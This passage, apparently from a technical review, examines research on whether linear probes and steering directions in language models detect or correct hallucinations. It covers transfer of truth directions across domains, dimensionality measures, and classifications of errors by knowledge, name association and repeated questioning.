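The two measures can have opposite signs. Suppose each activation consists of two independent numbers, with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes are w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes seem almost opposite. The Mahalanobis cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83. The probes give the second number opposite weights, but the first number varies so much more that their scores are strongly correlated.

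Across all pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis similarity accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (measured by R²), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the Mahalanobis similarity always accounted for at least 95%, while the ordinary cosine accounted for as little as 1%.

The 98% is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data (its numerator is their covariance). If a domain's own probe is nearly perfect, any other probe whose scores correlate strongly with it must also do well. The measure also requires a probe trained on labels from the test domain, so it can't be used to predict how a detector will do on a kind of hallucination that nobody has labelled yet. The result is still good evidence that nearly perpendicular weights are a poor guide to whether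 two probes detect the same thing.

### What remains after erasing a direction

Ying and colleagues next looked for directions at each level of generality. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical claims to 100% on insider trading, and the next few also worked across all domains. After removing these and other widely shared directions, they trained probes on single domains. Most of the resulting directions were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others.

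The domain-specific directions are more convincing than the five general ones. The general directions are perpendicular in the ordinary sense, but Ying and colleagues argue that perpendicular probes can still give correlated scores, so the five directions may not be five independent signals.

To look for directions shared by some types of truth but not all, they used LEACE, a method that changes activations as little as possible while making a chosen label undetectable to any linear probe. After one type of truth was erased, probes for that type performed at chance, as intended. Probes for the other types remained nearly perfect on their own data, so they hadn't depended on the erased part. However, they still transferred to some types but no longer to others. A mathematical model of the overlaps fitted these results best when most of the shared directions were common to groups of three to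 six domains, rather than to all domains or only one.

The evidence is closest to a shared subspace in which each kind of hallucination has some directions in common with related kinds and others of its own. It doesn't match any of the simple hypotheses (one direction, a small shared subspace, or separate mechanisms).

The general directions also did poorly at steering. In a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, Ying and colleagues added directions to the activations during 1,024 factual questions. They compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. On average, domain-specific directions raised the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5% (0.05 on a log scale), and the general direction lowered it by about 7% (0.07). The effect was smallest where the model already preferred the wrong answer, and those are the cases a remedy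 for hallucination would have to fix. So a direction could be general enough to help detect falsehoods in many domains without helping to correct them.

How much two kinds of hallucination have in common also depends on how the model was trained. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, which have only been pretrained. Probes trained on the types of truth other than ethical scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Two pairs of Qwen models showed the same drop, but only with a stronger penalty on large weights. Developers who retrain a model may therefore have to refit its detectors, even if it still makes the same kinds of error.

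### From lies to hallucinations

Unlike a lie in the sycophantic set, a hallucination need not conflict with another answer from the same model. In that set, the conflict is recorded because the model has already answered the same question differently without pressure. The closest equivalent is hallucination despite knowledge (HK+), where the model gives the correct answer under other prompts. The invented birthplace of Brenda Johnston is less similar, because the model has no better answer to give.

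The claims in the five types of truth also differ from hallucinations. Most are basic and widely known, and another model wrote them. A probe trained on them learns how Llama's activations differ between familiar truths and obvious falsehoods. But when Llama writes "Portland", it may have no information that marks the answer as false. Lee and colleagues also found that a direction that works on supplied text can fail on a model's own answers.

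If a probe trained to detect invented birthplaces fails on unfaithful summaries, that failure on its own doesn't rule out a direction common to both. Nor does a small cosine similarity between separate probes for the two kinds of hallucination. Researchers would need to train a probe on both kinds together, compare the probes' scores rather than their weights, and then test the jointly trained probe on a third kind.

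### How the layer, the instructions and the difficulty matter

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show that a probe can fail to transfer for more mundane reasons. They tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and trained a separate probe at every layer. The simplest statements had the form "The city of Paris is in France". Harder ones contained a negation, combined two facts, or required the model to count how many cities in a list are in a given country. A separate group contained sums with one, two or three operations.

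A probe trained on the simple city statements was almost perfect on new ones from layer 4 onwards. But between layers 4 and 10, its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning it ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. This is much like the second number in the worked example, which separates true from false in opposite ways in the two domains. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers. At layer 7, a direction that reverses with the word "not" accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and a direction unaffected by negation accounted for about 10%. The two were about equal by layer 12, and the direction unaffected by negation dominated in deeper layers.

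Researchers who test only one layer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Bürger and colleagues reported in 2024 that representing truth takes two dimensions, one of which depends on negation. Poulis and colleagues found that the layer used in that study is at the crossover, and they consider the two dimensions a stage in the model's processing rather than a permanent feature.

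A detector fitted to one prompt format may also fail in another, even when the kind of error is the same. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" Probes trained on the two versions were nearly perpendicular for simple facts. That may exaggerate the difference, given what Ying and colleagues found about ordinary cosines, but probes trained on bare statements also did much worse at certain layers when the question was present, and the gap was consistently large for the counting tasks. But the question helped some probes transfer between tasks. A probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to simple facts without the question, but reached 0.96 on average with instructions of this kind.

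Difficulty had the largest effect. Statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, require counting. With only two cities, the model can check each one without counting. A probe trained on the two-city version had an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city version, while a probe trained directly on five cities reached 0.82, so the first probe missed a signal that was there. The results for sums were less clear. A probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three, but in one prompt format even a probe trained on three operations reached only 0.59. There may have been little linear signal in that format, perhaps because the model hadn't worked out the sum.

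Poulis and colleagues trained each probe on one task at a time, so a direction common to all their tasks could still exist. Harder statements were also longer, which they acknowledge as a possible confound. They studied whether the model represents a given statement as true, not the model's own answers. Hallucination research should compare tasks of similar difficulty, because a probe that transfers poorly from short trivia answers to multi-step reasoning might reflect the difficulty of the task and not a different kind of failure.

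### From questions to dialogue and summaries

Transfer between tasks is also uneven for contextual hallucination. Rathmayr and colleagues trained their observer probes on RAGTruth and tested them on HaluEval without further training. Across four observers, AUROC ranged from 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering, from 0.682 to 0.804 for dialogue, and from 0.643 to 0.704 for summaries.

RAGTruth contains no dialogue, which probably explains part of the drop on dialogue. It does contain summaries, but the probes still scored 0.10 to 0.17 lower on HaluEval's summaries than on RAGTruth's, so the signal evidently can differ between datasets even when the task is nominally the same. Hussain and Kantarcioglu showed that HaluEval's wrong answers are easy to recognise from their wording, so the high score on question answering may come partly from the test being easy.

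Rathmayr and colleagues used HaluEval only for testing, so they had no probe trained on its summaries for comparison. The low scores could mean that HaluEval's hallucinated summaries leave a different trace or a weak one, or that the two collections label hallucinations differently.

Another of their experiments comes closer to comparing a wrong birthplace with an unfaithful summary. They trained probes to predict whether answers to ordinary questions were correct, with no document present, and tested them on RAGTruth. They used 428,619 training examples for three observers and 100,000 for the fourth. The AUROC was only between 0.642 and 0.723, well below that of the probes trained on the much smaller RAGTruth set.

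Factual errors and contextual hallucinations may share a direction, but this experiment provides little evidence that they do. A shared subspace would predict this kind of partial transfer, but response length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664 on RAGTruth, and the transferred probes hardly improve on that crude signal. The comparison with probes trained on RAGTruth is also unfair to the transferred probes, which used compressed versions of the observers and had no protection against overfitting. Without that protection, the probes trained on RAGTruth scored 0.786 to 0.851, which narrows the gap to between 0.080 and 0.208.

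### How many dimensions does the signal need?

A probe gives a single number, whereas the difference between hallucinated and sound activations could extend in several directions. One way to count them is to subtract the average sound activation from each hallucinated one and find the perpendicular directions along which the results are most spread out. If σᵢ² is the amount of spread along direction i, the participation ratio is

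PR = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)² / (σ₁⁴ + σ₂⁴ + …).

PR is 1 if all the spread lies along one direction and 5 if it is split equally among five. If the spreads along three directions are 6, 3 and 1, PR is 100/46, or about 2.2, and the leading direction has 60% of the total.

In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) calculated this for five models that take both images and text. They asked the models whether an object appears in a picture, choosing absent objects that often occur alongside the ones shown. The models wrongly answered "yes" in 13% to 16% of cases.

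To find the parts of the network involved, they added noise to the image until the model was guessing, then restored the original output of one attention or feed-forward part at a time. Restoring some parts helped the right answer more on questions the model normally got right, and they called these parts the grounding pathway. Other parts had a greater effect on questions where the model hallucinated, and they called these the hallucination pathway. The two pathways together contained between 26 and 48 parts in each model. On hallucinated questions, restoring grounding parts usually pushed the model towards the wrong answer. This is partly expected, because restoring any part of the original run tends to restore the original answer, which was wrong on those questions.

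For the parts in the hallucination pathway, the average participation ratio ranged from 2.4 in InternVL3-8B to 6.8 in LLaVA-v1.6-7B. The leading direction accounted for 45% to 69% of the spread. Covering 90% of it took about 8 to 32 directions, depending on the model. Liu and colleagues conclude that the hallucination signal has several dimensions and that no single direction could capture it.

The participation ratio doesn't establish this, because hallucinated activations also differ from each other for ordinary reasons, such as the content of the picture. Suppose that hallucination shifts every activation by exactly 2 units along one direction, in a space of 100 dimensions with noise of variance 1 in each. The spread is then 4 + 1 = 5 along that direction and 1 along each of the other 99, so

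PR = (5 + 99)² / (5² + 99) = 10,816/124 ≈ 87.

The signal has one dimension and the participation ratio is 87. To interpret their figures, Liu and colleagues would also need to measure the spread of activations when the model isn't hallucinating, and see what hallucination adds. They decline to interpret the same measure for the grounding pathway because it would reflect variation between images, but that objection also applies to the hallucination pathway. All their examples involve one kind of error, so even if they had correctly found several dimensions, that wouldn't show how different kinds of error are related.

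Their interventions are more informative. Weakening the outputs of the hallucination pathway reduced the rate of false "yes" answers by an average of 7.4 percentage points. Steering with directions found by probes reduced it by 4.1 points, and removing the difference-of-means direction didn't reduce it in any of the three models they tried. In InternVL3-8B, however, steering reduced the rate slightly more than weakening the outputs did (11 points compared with 10). Weakening the pathway's outputs also reduces everything else they contribute, so the greater effect in the other models isn't necessarily due to additional hallucination directions.

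Liu and colleagues then applied the same weakening to other kinds of hallucination, without further adjustment. Errors about relations between objects fell by 36% to 47% in three of the five models. Errors about attributes, such as an object's colour, fell noticeably in only two, by 17% and 23%. Relational errors may therefore have more in common with invented objects than attribute errors do. Finding a pathway directly from attribute errors would be a stronger test, which Liu and colleagues propose as the next step.

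### Clusters of directions

Other researchers on vision-language models assume that one direction isn't enough. In *Beyond Global Editing*, Cheraghian, Dastmalchi and colleagues (2026) describe errors about objects, attributes and relations as having distinct directions that overlap only partly. They had a strong language model such as GPT-4 add errors of all three kinds to accurate captions, measured how each error shifted the vision-language model's activations, and sorted the shifts into clusters. Each cluster defines a small subspace. For a new image, their method estimates which subspaces are relevant and removes a weighted mixture of them.

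The clusters themselves aren't evidence for distinct kinds of hallucination, because they come from k-means, which produces as many clusters as the researcher asks for, even from data with no natural groups. The clusters might also reflect the subject of the picture or the wording of the caption. They would count as kinds of hallucination only if most of the object errors fell into some clusters and most of the attribute errors into others.

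In *MAST*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared directions between clusters of examples in LLaVA-v1.5-7B, using tasks on spatial relations, counting, distance and depth. For each task, they formed five clusters, picked one representative example from each, and took the difference in activations between a right and a wrong answer. The average cosine between these differences was 0.03 for distance, 0.06 for depth, 0.22 for relations and 0.36 for counting.

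These low values are weak evidence that the directions are nearly unrelated, because differences taken from single examples are noisy. In the 100-dimensional example above, two activations with the same shift have an expected dot product of 4 and an average squared length of 104, so their cosine is typically only about 0.04. The steering results are better evidence for separate directions. Steering LLaVA with one average direction for all inputs gave 50% accuracy on the four tasks, about the same as no steering (51%). Choosing directions from the clusters nearest to each question raised accuracy to 68%. In Qwen2-VL-7B, which started at 77%, the gain was only about 3 points. The LLaVA results suggest that the model needs different corrections for different inputs, although the clusters separate visual tasks rather than kinds of hallucination.

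A correction can also work without anyone deciding how many directions there are. Ali, Zoabi and colleagues (2026), in *Wiener Representation Filtering for VLM Hallucination Suppression*, adapted a technique for removing noise from signals. For each direction they estimate how much truthful captions vary (τ²) and how large the difference between hallucinated and truthful captions is (λ), then multiply the activation along that direction by

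τ² / (τ² + λ).

If τ² is 4, a quarter of the activation along that direction remains when λ is 12, and 91% remains when λ is 0.4. Another setting strengthens or weakens the reduction overall. Ali and colleagues report that the largest differences lie along a few directions, with smaller differences along many others, and that the filter reduced invented objects in several models. The method would work with one strong direction or twenty moderate ones, so its success isn't evidence for one over the other.

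These results are only a rough guide to text-only models. An invented object in a caption conflicts with a picture the model was given, so it is more like a contextual hallucination than like a wrong birthplace. In the questions Liu and colleagues used, the object is also absent, so the hallucinated answer is always "yes" and the correct answer is always "no". A direction that separates the two might simply represent a tendency to answer "yes". When Liu and colleagues steered InternVL3-8B too strongly against hallucination, the share of present objects it correctly recognised fell from 92% to 73%.

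## Do internal signals show that an answer is false, or that the model is guessing?

A probe that gives high scores to a model's wrong answers may be detecting that the answers are false, or that the model has little stored information about the subject and is guessing. The difference only matters for errors that don't come from missing information, such as "Chicago". A probe for falsehood should give that answer a high score, but a probe for guessing should not.

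To run this test, researchers have to sort wrong answers by what the model has stored. They can't observe this directly, so they have either blocked the model's access to the name in the question and checked whether the answer changes, or reworded the question and checked whether the right answer appears.

### Cutting off the name

Cheang and colleagues turned facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, into 12,293 incomplete sentences such as "The name of the father of … is". The missing fact is a father, mother, spouse or date of birth. The researchers left out places because a correct answer could be a city, a state or a country, so the "Chicago" example is an illustration, not a test item. LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 completed each sentence with the most probable token at every step.

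The researchers then ran each sentence again while blocking attention to the tokens of the person's name, so that later tokens received no information about who the sentence was about. This should change the next-token probabilities a lot if the answer depends on stored information about that person, but hardly at all if the model would have written much the same for anyone.

Cheang and colleagues measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the original set of probabilities, Q the set after blocking, and M = (P + Q)/2 their average, then

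JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M),

where the sums run over all possible tokens. The result is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no possible token in common. Suppose that only two answers are possible and that blocking the name makes them equally likely. If the model originally gave one of them a probability of 90%, the divergence is 0.15. If it gave that answer 60%, the divergence is only 0.007.

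A wrong answer counts as an associated hallucination if its divergence is above the average for correct answers, and as an unassociated one otherwise. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated. Mistral's figures were similar (3,354, 1,284 and 7,655).

"Unassociated" is relative here. The threshold is an average, so many correct answers presumably fall below it too, and a wrong answer that depends moderately on the name falls into the same group as a pure guess.

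### What the detectors picked up

For each type of error, Cheang and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 hallucinations, then tested them on 200 of each. They also tried two signals that need no probe: the probability the model gave its answer, and the number of times people viewed the subject's Wikipedia page each month. These are the AUROCs for LLaMA-3-8B, averaged over five random splits of the data:

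| Signal | Associated | Unassociated |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the end of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Every signal separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers well, but none separated associated ones well. On Mistral, the scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.63 for associated hallucinations and from 0.81 to 0.92 for unassociated ones. Checking whether five sampled answers to the same question agreed also worked poorly for associated hallucinations. On LLaMA, this check had an AUROC of 0.62 for associated hallucinations and 0.84 for unassociated ones.

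Page views, which come from outside the model, scored 0.87 at detecting unassociated hallucinations, and the best probe improved on that by only 0.06. For the least viewed people, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated hallucinations, 1% were associated ones and 5% were correct. For the most viewed, the shares were 34%, 14% and 52%. Associated hallucinations therefore made up about 1% of the errors about obscure people and 29% of the errors about famous ones. A detector will thus score better on a test set full of obscure names than on the famous people whom users presumably ask about more often.

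The activations at the last token suggest what the probes detect. At layer 25 of LLaMA, activations for different correct answers had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, as did those for different associated hallucinations. Activations for unassociated hallucinations were more alike, at about 0.5. Cheang and colleagues propose that information about a particular person moves the activation to a different place for each name, and that when little such information arrives, the activations stay close together and mostly reflect the sentence's wording. A probe can detect that cluster without detecting whether the answer is true.

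A pooled score would hide most of this. A probe that matched the best scores on both types would have an AUROC of 0.89 on LLaMA's actual mixture of errors. Including associated hallucinations in the training data lowered the AUROC on unassociated ones from about 0.9 to about 0.8.

The researchers then tried to train LLaMA to decline questions it would get wrong. They trained it to refuse 1,000 questions that had produced one type of hallucination, kept its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly, and tested it on new questions. After training on unassociated hallucinations, the model refused 82% of the new questions that had produced that type of error, compared with only 33% when training and testing both used associated hallucinations.

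In the first experiment, the model trained to decline unassociated errors also refused 28% of the questions that had produced associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it treated the two groups almost identically. This is consistent with the model having learned to refuse when it has little information about a person, perhaps by adjusting an existing circuit that controls whether it answers. Learning that rule would not lead it to refuse an answer that draws on a strong but misleading association.

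### Are the results built into the labels?

Cheang and colleagues also blocked attention from the last token to the name at different layers, corrupted the activations at the name's tokens, and corrupted those at the last token. All three interventions changed the output much more for correct answers and associated hallucinations than for unassociated hallucinations. The researchers take this as a sign that correct answers and associated hallucinations come from the same process.

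This is partly circular. The researchers chose associated hallucinations because blocking attention to the name had a large effect, so finding a large effect again shows nothing new. They acknowledge this but argue that the other two interventions provide independent support.

That reply is only partly convincing. Information about a name can leave the name's tokens only through attention, so corrupting those tokens interrupts the same route as blocking attention to them. Corrupting the last token is a different operation, but its effect probably depends on how concentrated the original probabilities were. The two-answer example shows that the probabilities can change more when the output is confident, and the labelling rule already favours confident outputs.

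Measurements that don't disrupt the model are better evidence. Page views differ between associated and unassociated hallucinations, even though they weren't used to label them. The activation vectors at the name's tokens were nearly the same length for associated hallucinations and correct answers, but about 5% shorter for unassociated hallucinations in layers 10 to 15. Earlier research had linked shorter vectors to names that are rare in the training text.

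The labels also affect the probe scores. Imagine a probe that can read only how strongly an answer depends on the name. Every associated hallucination lies above the average for correct answers. If correct answers are spread evenly around that average, half of them lie below it, and the hallucination outranks them all. Among the other half, it outranks about one in two if its strength is typical of that half. Such a probe would have an AUROC of

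0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

on associated hallucinations, without any information about truth. The best observed score was 0.69. Cheang and colleagues' probes may therefore have detected no sign of falsehood at all in these errors, even though they did somewhat better than chance.

However, the labelling would not have removed any strong signal of falsehood in the activations. The low scores are therefore good evidence that the activations at these places in the network contained no strong signal that a linear probe could find. A weaker signal might take more than 2,000 training examples to detect.

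### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) had already divided errors differently, by whether the same model can produce the right answer. It calls errors from ignorance HK− (hallucination without knowledge) and errors despite knowledge HK+ (hallucination with knowledge).

Simhi and colleagues used trivia questions from two public collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Gemma-2-9B. Each model received three solved examples and then answered each question six times, once with its most probable answer and five times with some randomness. A question counted as HK− if none of the six answers matched the reference answer, and the model counted as having the knowledge if all six did. They left out questions that the model answered correctly one to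 five times.

Few questions fell in that middle group. *HACK*, a follow-up also led by Simhi, reports that Llama answered 66.0% of the TriviaQA questions correctly all six times, 30.6% never, and 3.4% only some of the time. On Natural Questions, the corresponding shares were 30.8%, 64.4% and 4.8%. Exact match is a strict standard, but the researchers checked 40 apparent hallucinations by hand and found only one that was essentially correct. A bigger uncertainty is that a model may have stored a fact that it doesn't produce in any of the six attempts, so some HK− questions may belong in the other group.

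To find HK+ errors, Simhi and colleagues took the questions that each model had always answered correctly and asked them again with altered prompts. The mildest prompt asks for entirely factual and precise answers. In another, a fictional person asks for help with very hard questions. A third contains typing errors and describes two students, Alice and Bob, who need only half marks to pass a test. The harshest begins with three wrong answers to other questions, for example that the element with the symbol H is helium.

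Between 4% and 24% of the answers were now wrong, with the highest rates under the harshest prompt. Even the request for accuracy produced errors. Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but with that request in the prompt it named the Arctic fox. Mistral changed its answer for the location of the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific.

These errors were easier to correct than errors from ignorance. Adding an instruction to be accurate despite any problems in the text corrected between 9% and 51% of HK+ errors, depending on the model, the questions and the prompt, but at most 3.2% of HK− errors.

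*HACK* used steering to check its division of errors into HK+ and HK−. For each type, it calculated a difference-of-means direction pointing towards correct answers and added it to 48 attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry out attention. On TriviaQA, steering corrected 13% to 21% of HK+ errors and 5% to 7% of HK− errors. The paper argues that steering adds no facts, so it can help only where the model already has the answer.

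The gap supports the distinction but doesn't show that the steering direction represents truth. By definition, the model answers an HK+ question correctly under another prompt, so many disturbances might restore the right answer. The comparison would be stronger with a random direction of the same size as a control, because that might also correct some HK+ errors and almost no HK− ones.

### Can a probe tell the two types apart?

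Simhi and colleagues trained linear probes on activations at the last token of the answer to distinguish three equally sized groups: wrong answers where the model lacked the knowledge (HK−), wrong answers where it had the knowledge (HK+), and correct answers. The best accuracy was 60% to 70% under the harshest prompt and around 50% under the milder ones, compared with 33% for random guessing.

These scores are above chance, but the groups overlap considerably. A probe that perfectly separated one group from the other two, then guessed between those two, would be right 67% of the time, so an accuracy of 50% means that no group can be cleanly separated from the others. That includes errors from ignorance, which seems at odds with the high scores for unassociated hallucinations in Cheang and colleagues' data. However, the two categories differ, and trivia questions about many subjects may be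 harder to sort than four kinds of sentence about people.

Comparing HK+ errors with correct answers is a more direct test of whether probes detect only ignorance. Both groups contain only questions that the model answered correctly six times out of six, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting missing knowledge. Simhi and colleagues found that probes could distinguish the groups better than chance. *HACK* then tested the same kind of probe under prompts it hadn't seen in training, and the probe's accuracy was within five percentage points of that of a probe trained on the new prompt.

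This transfer suggests that the probes detect more than the peculiarities of one prompt. In a given model, any two settings shared only 29% to 47% of their HK+ errors, so the probes were not just tested on the same errors they were trained on. But the overlap could still have inflated their scores, because a probe might recognise questions from its training data unless the researchers kept those out of the test.

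The errors varied even more between models. Among questions that two models could both answer, the overlap between their HK+ errors was only 0.09 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. This may help explain why probes do worse when their training data aren't specific to the model.

Probes trained on the last token of the question could also predict whether Mistral was about to make an HK+ error. This signal could reflect a problem with recalling the fact, or weaker knowledge of the answer than six correct attempts suggest. It can't be a judgement about a particular false answer, since the model hasn't written one yet.

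### Wrong and certain

If HK+ errors are just cases where the model is less sure, a probe for uncertainty should detect them. *HACK* therefore adds certainty as a second axis and measures it in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, it sets the threshold between certain and uncertain at the value that best separates correct answers from hallucinations.

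Models were more certain on average when they answered correctly. But between 9% and 43% of HK+ errors were above the certainty threshold, depending on the model, dataset and measure. The researchers call these cases certainty misalignment, because the model gives a wrong answer with high certainty although it can give the right one.

Models tuned to follow instructions had more extreme probabilities. About 20% of the base Mistral model's HK+ errors had a probability of at least 0.5, whereas about 20% of the tuned version's had at least 0.9. The problem persisted in the larger Gemma-2-27B, whose errors were about as certain as those of the 9-billion-parameter version, or slightly more so.

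These errors also recurred across prompts more often than chance would predict. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by probability, the overlap between the high-certainty errors in two settings was 26% to 41%, compared with 5% to 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. The researchers conclude that the errors aren't random noise. But we would expect some extra overlap if certainty depends more on the question than on the prompt.

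The researchers then tested methods for preventing hallucinations on the high-certainty errors alone. Methods that make a model abstain when it is uncertain did well overall but much worse on these errors, which was almost guaranteed because the researchers had selected errors the model made with high certainty. More interestingly, ordinary linear probes did only slightly worse on high-certainty errors than on others. Training with a larger share of high-certainty errors improved on existing methods by 1 to 5 percentage points.

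So at least some probes detect something about HK+ errors besides low certainty and missing knowledge. They might be detecting a conflict between the answer and what the model has stored, which would be close to a signal of falsehood, or they might be detecting that the prompt has disrupted recall. *HACK* doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and all of its HK+ errors came from prompts written to provoke them.

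### Do these findings conflict?

*HACK* seems to show that a model's errors leave a consistent internal trace when it knows the right answer, but Cheang and colleagues found that associated hallucinations look like correct answers internally. Both studies used Mistral-7B-v0.3, so the choice of model doesn't explain the difference.

If a probe is right 65% of the time under the prompt it was trained on and 62% under a new one, it transfers well but still makes many mistakes. The three-way accuracy of about 50% under mild prompts suggests that the signal in the trivia data is also moderate. If so, the same weak signal could be consistent across prompts and still leave most HK+ errors mixed in with correct answers.

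The probes also used different parts of the text. *HACK*'s transfer tests used the end of the answer, where the model has processed its own words and its internal state could reflect a conflict between "Pacific" and what it has stored. Two of Cheang and colleagues' probes used the name and the attention to it, before the model had produced any answer. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Simhi and colleagues could predict some HK+ errors from the question alone.

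The most important difference is that associated hallucinations can include errors where the model doesn't know the right answer. These hallucinations depend strongly on the name in the question, but Cheang and colleagues' procedure doesn't check whether the model can answer correctly. If the training text contained a widespread false claim about a famous person, the model might repeat it under every prompt. That answer would count as both associated and HK−. A probe trained on HK+ errors might miss it entirely, since the model has no correct answer that conflicts with the false one.

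The two results are therefore compatible. Researchers could compare them directly by applying both tests to the same answers, and by training a probe on associated HK+ errors and then testing it on associated HK− errors. If the probe worked only on the HK+ errors, it would be detecting a conflict with stored knowledge. If it also worked on the HK− errors, we would have better reason to think the signal indicates falsehood.

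### When one right answer is enough

A newer classification tests knowledge differently and treats admissions of uncertainty separately. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed 91 papers on hallucination in text and found that only 35% defined it as a confident error. They propose using the term only for confident errors and dividing these into confabulations and semantic illusions. The term "semantic illusion" comes from experiments on human memory. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often answer "two", even though they know it was Noah.

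Their rule applies to questions that the model gets wrong under the original prompt. The researchers ask each question again using paraphrases, different instructions and different amounts of randomness, without adding hints. They then give it one of three labels:

- Semantic illusion: at least one of these attempts produces the correct answer.
- Expressed uncertainty: no attempt is correct, but in at least one the model indicates that it is unsure or doesn't know.
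- Confabulation: every attempt is wrong, and none expresses uncertainty.

Kim and colleagues applied the rule to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. When the models were instructed only to answer, 62% of the wrong answers were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding one instruction allowing them to say "I don't know" if uncertain reduced confabulations to 4% and raised expressed uncertainty to 32%. Most of the confabulations therefore came from questions on which the models would express uncertainty if the prompt allowed it.

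The researchers report that labels become fairly stable after about ten paraphrases. Adding more paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but not the reverse, so the share of errors labeled confabulations is an upper limit on the share where the model can't produce the right answer.

But one correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge. Suppose the model guesses independently each time, with a 5% chance of being right. The chance of at least one correct answer is then 40% after ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 79% after thirty. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases didn't give away the answer, but that doesn't rule out luck. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly under only 17% of paraphrases and Llama under 13%. HK+ requires six correct answers out of six, so many semantic illusions would fall in the middle group that Simhi and colleagues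 left out, or even in HK−.

The label for expressed uncertainty has a different problem, because it applies to the question rather than to the answer that the detector scores. A model may confidently give a false answer to the original prompt and then admit uncertainty under one of the alternative prompts. Kim and colleagues would then no longer call the original answer a hallucination, although it is false and presented as if it were sound. They count a high detector score in such cases as a failure, but for anyone reading the original answer, the detector would have been right.

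### Does Kim and colleagues' rule produce its own result?

Kim and colleagues evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The seven that estimate uncertainty corrected, on average, about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected and 4% of the confabulations. When models were invited to admit uncertainty, the figures were 30% and 2%.

One objection is that the rule guarantees this gap. It defines a confabulation as an error that dozens of attempts failed to correct, so another attempt will probably fail too. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods received only the original question, never the paraphrases or the labels, and that the gap also appears with methods that don't paraphrase, including some that work on internal activations.

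This shows that the methods didn't have access to the labels, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. An error is easier to fix by almost any means if the model answers the question correctly 15% of the time than if it never does. The same applies to Simhi and colleagues' prompt for accuracy and to steering in *HACK*, since both studies sorted questions by past success and then measured further success. The results usefully show that the sorting predicts which errors are correctable, but not that the two types of error have different mechanisms inside the network.

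Methods that supply outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of the confabulations they detected, a lower rate than for semantic illusions. The reason is less obvious, because in principle these methods provide exactly what the model lacks. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added information often doesn't contain the missing fact.

The detection results also depend less on the rule, because it doesn't specify which errors should leave an internal signal. Among methods that estimate uncertainty, those that read internal states were best at detecting confabulations, and they detected more confabulations than semantic illusions. We would expect this if internal signals mainly reflect missing knowledge. But only four methods read internal states, and several combined them with other signals, so this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of probes would be.

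### Where the classifications differ

The three classifications match for clear cases of ignorance and for a slip on a well-known fact, but they mostly differ for cases in between. The table shows how each would probably classify five hypothetical errors.

| Error | By dependence on the name | By knowledge | By repeated questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents an unknown person's father and never admits uncertainty | Unassociated | HK− | Confabulation |
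| Does the same, but admits uncertainty under one prompt | Unassociated | HK− | Expressed uncertainty |
| Usually names a famous person's father correctly, but names another relative under one prompt | Associated | HK+ | Semantic illusion |
| Guesses a date of birth correctly in one attempt out of thirty | Unassociated | HK− or left out | Semantic illusion |
| Repeats a common false claim about a famous person under every prompt | Associated | HK− | Confabulation |

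The case in the last row is the hardest for an internal detector to catch. The model draws on a strong association, so it isn't guessing in the ordinary sense, and it has no correct answer that another prompt could bring out. If the network stores a false claim in the same way as a true one, there may be no internal difference between them, and only an outside source can show that the answer is wrong.

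Kim and colleagues' results hint that such errors are harder to detect than other confabulations. After the model was invited to admit uncertainty, 4% of wrong answers remained confabulations, meaning that the model expressed no uncertainty about them under any prompt. The seven methods that estimate uncertainty missed half of these on average, compared with about a third of all confabulations before the invitation, which removed most of the cases in which the model would admit uncertainty. However, the methods varied widely, and some of the remaining answers may be persistent inventions rather than learned falsehoods.

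## Which computations go wrong?

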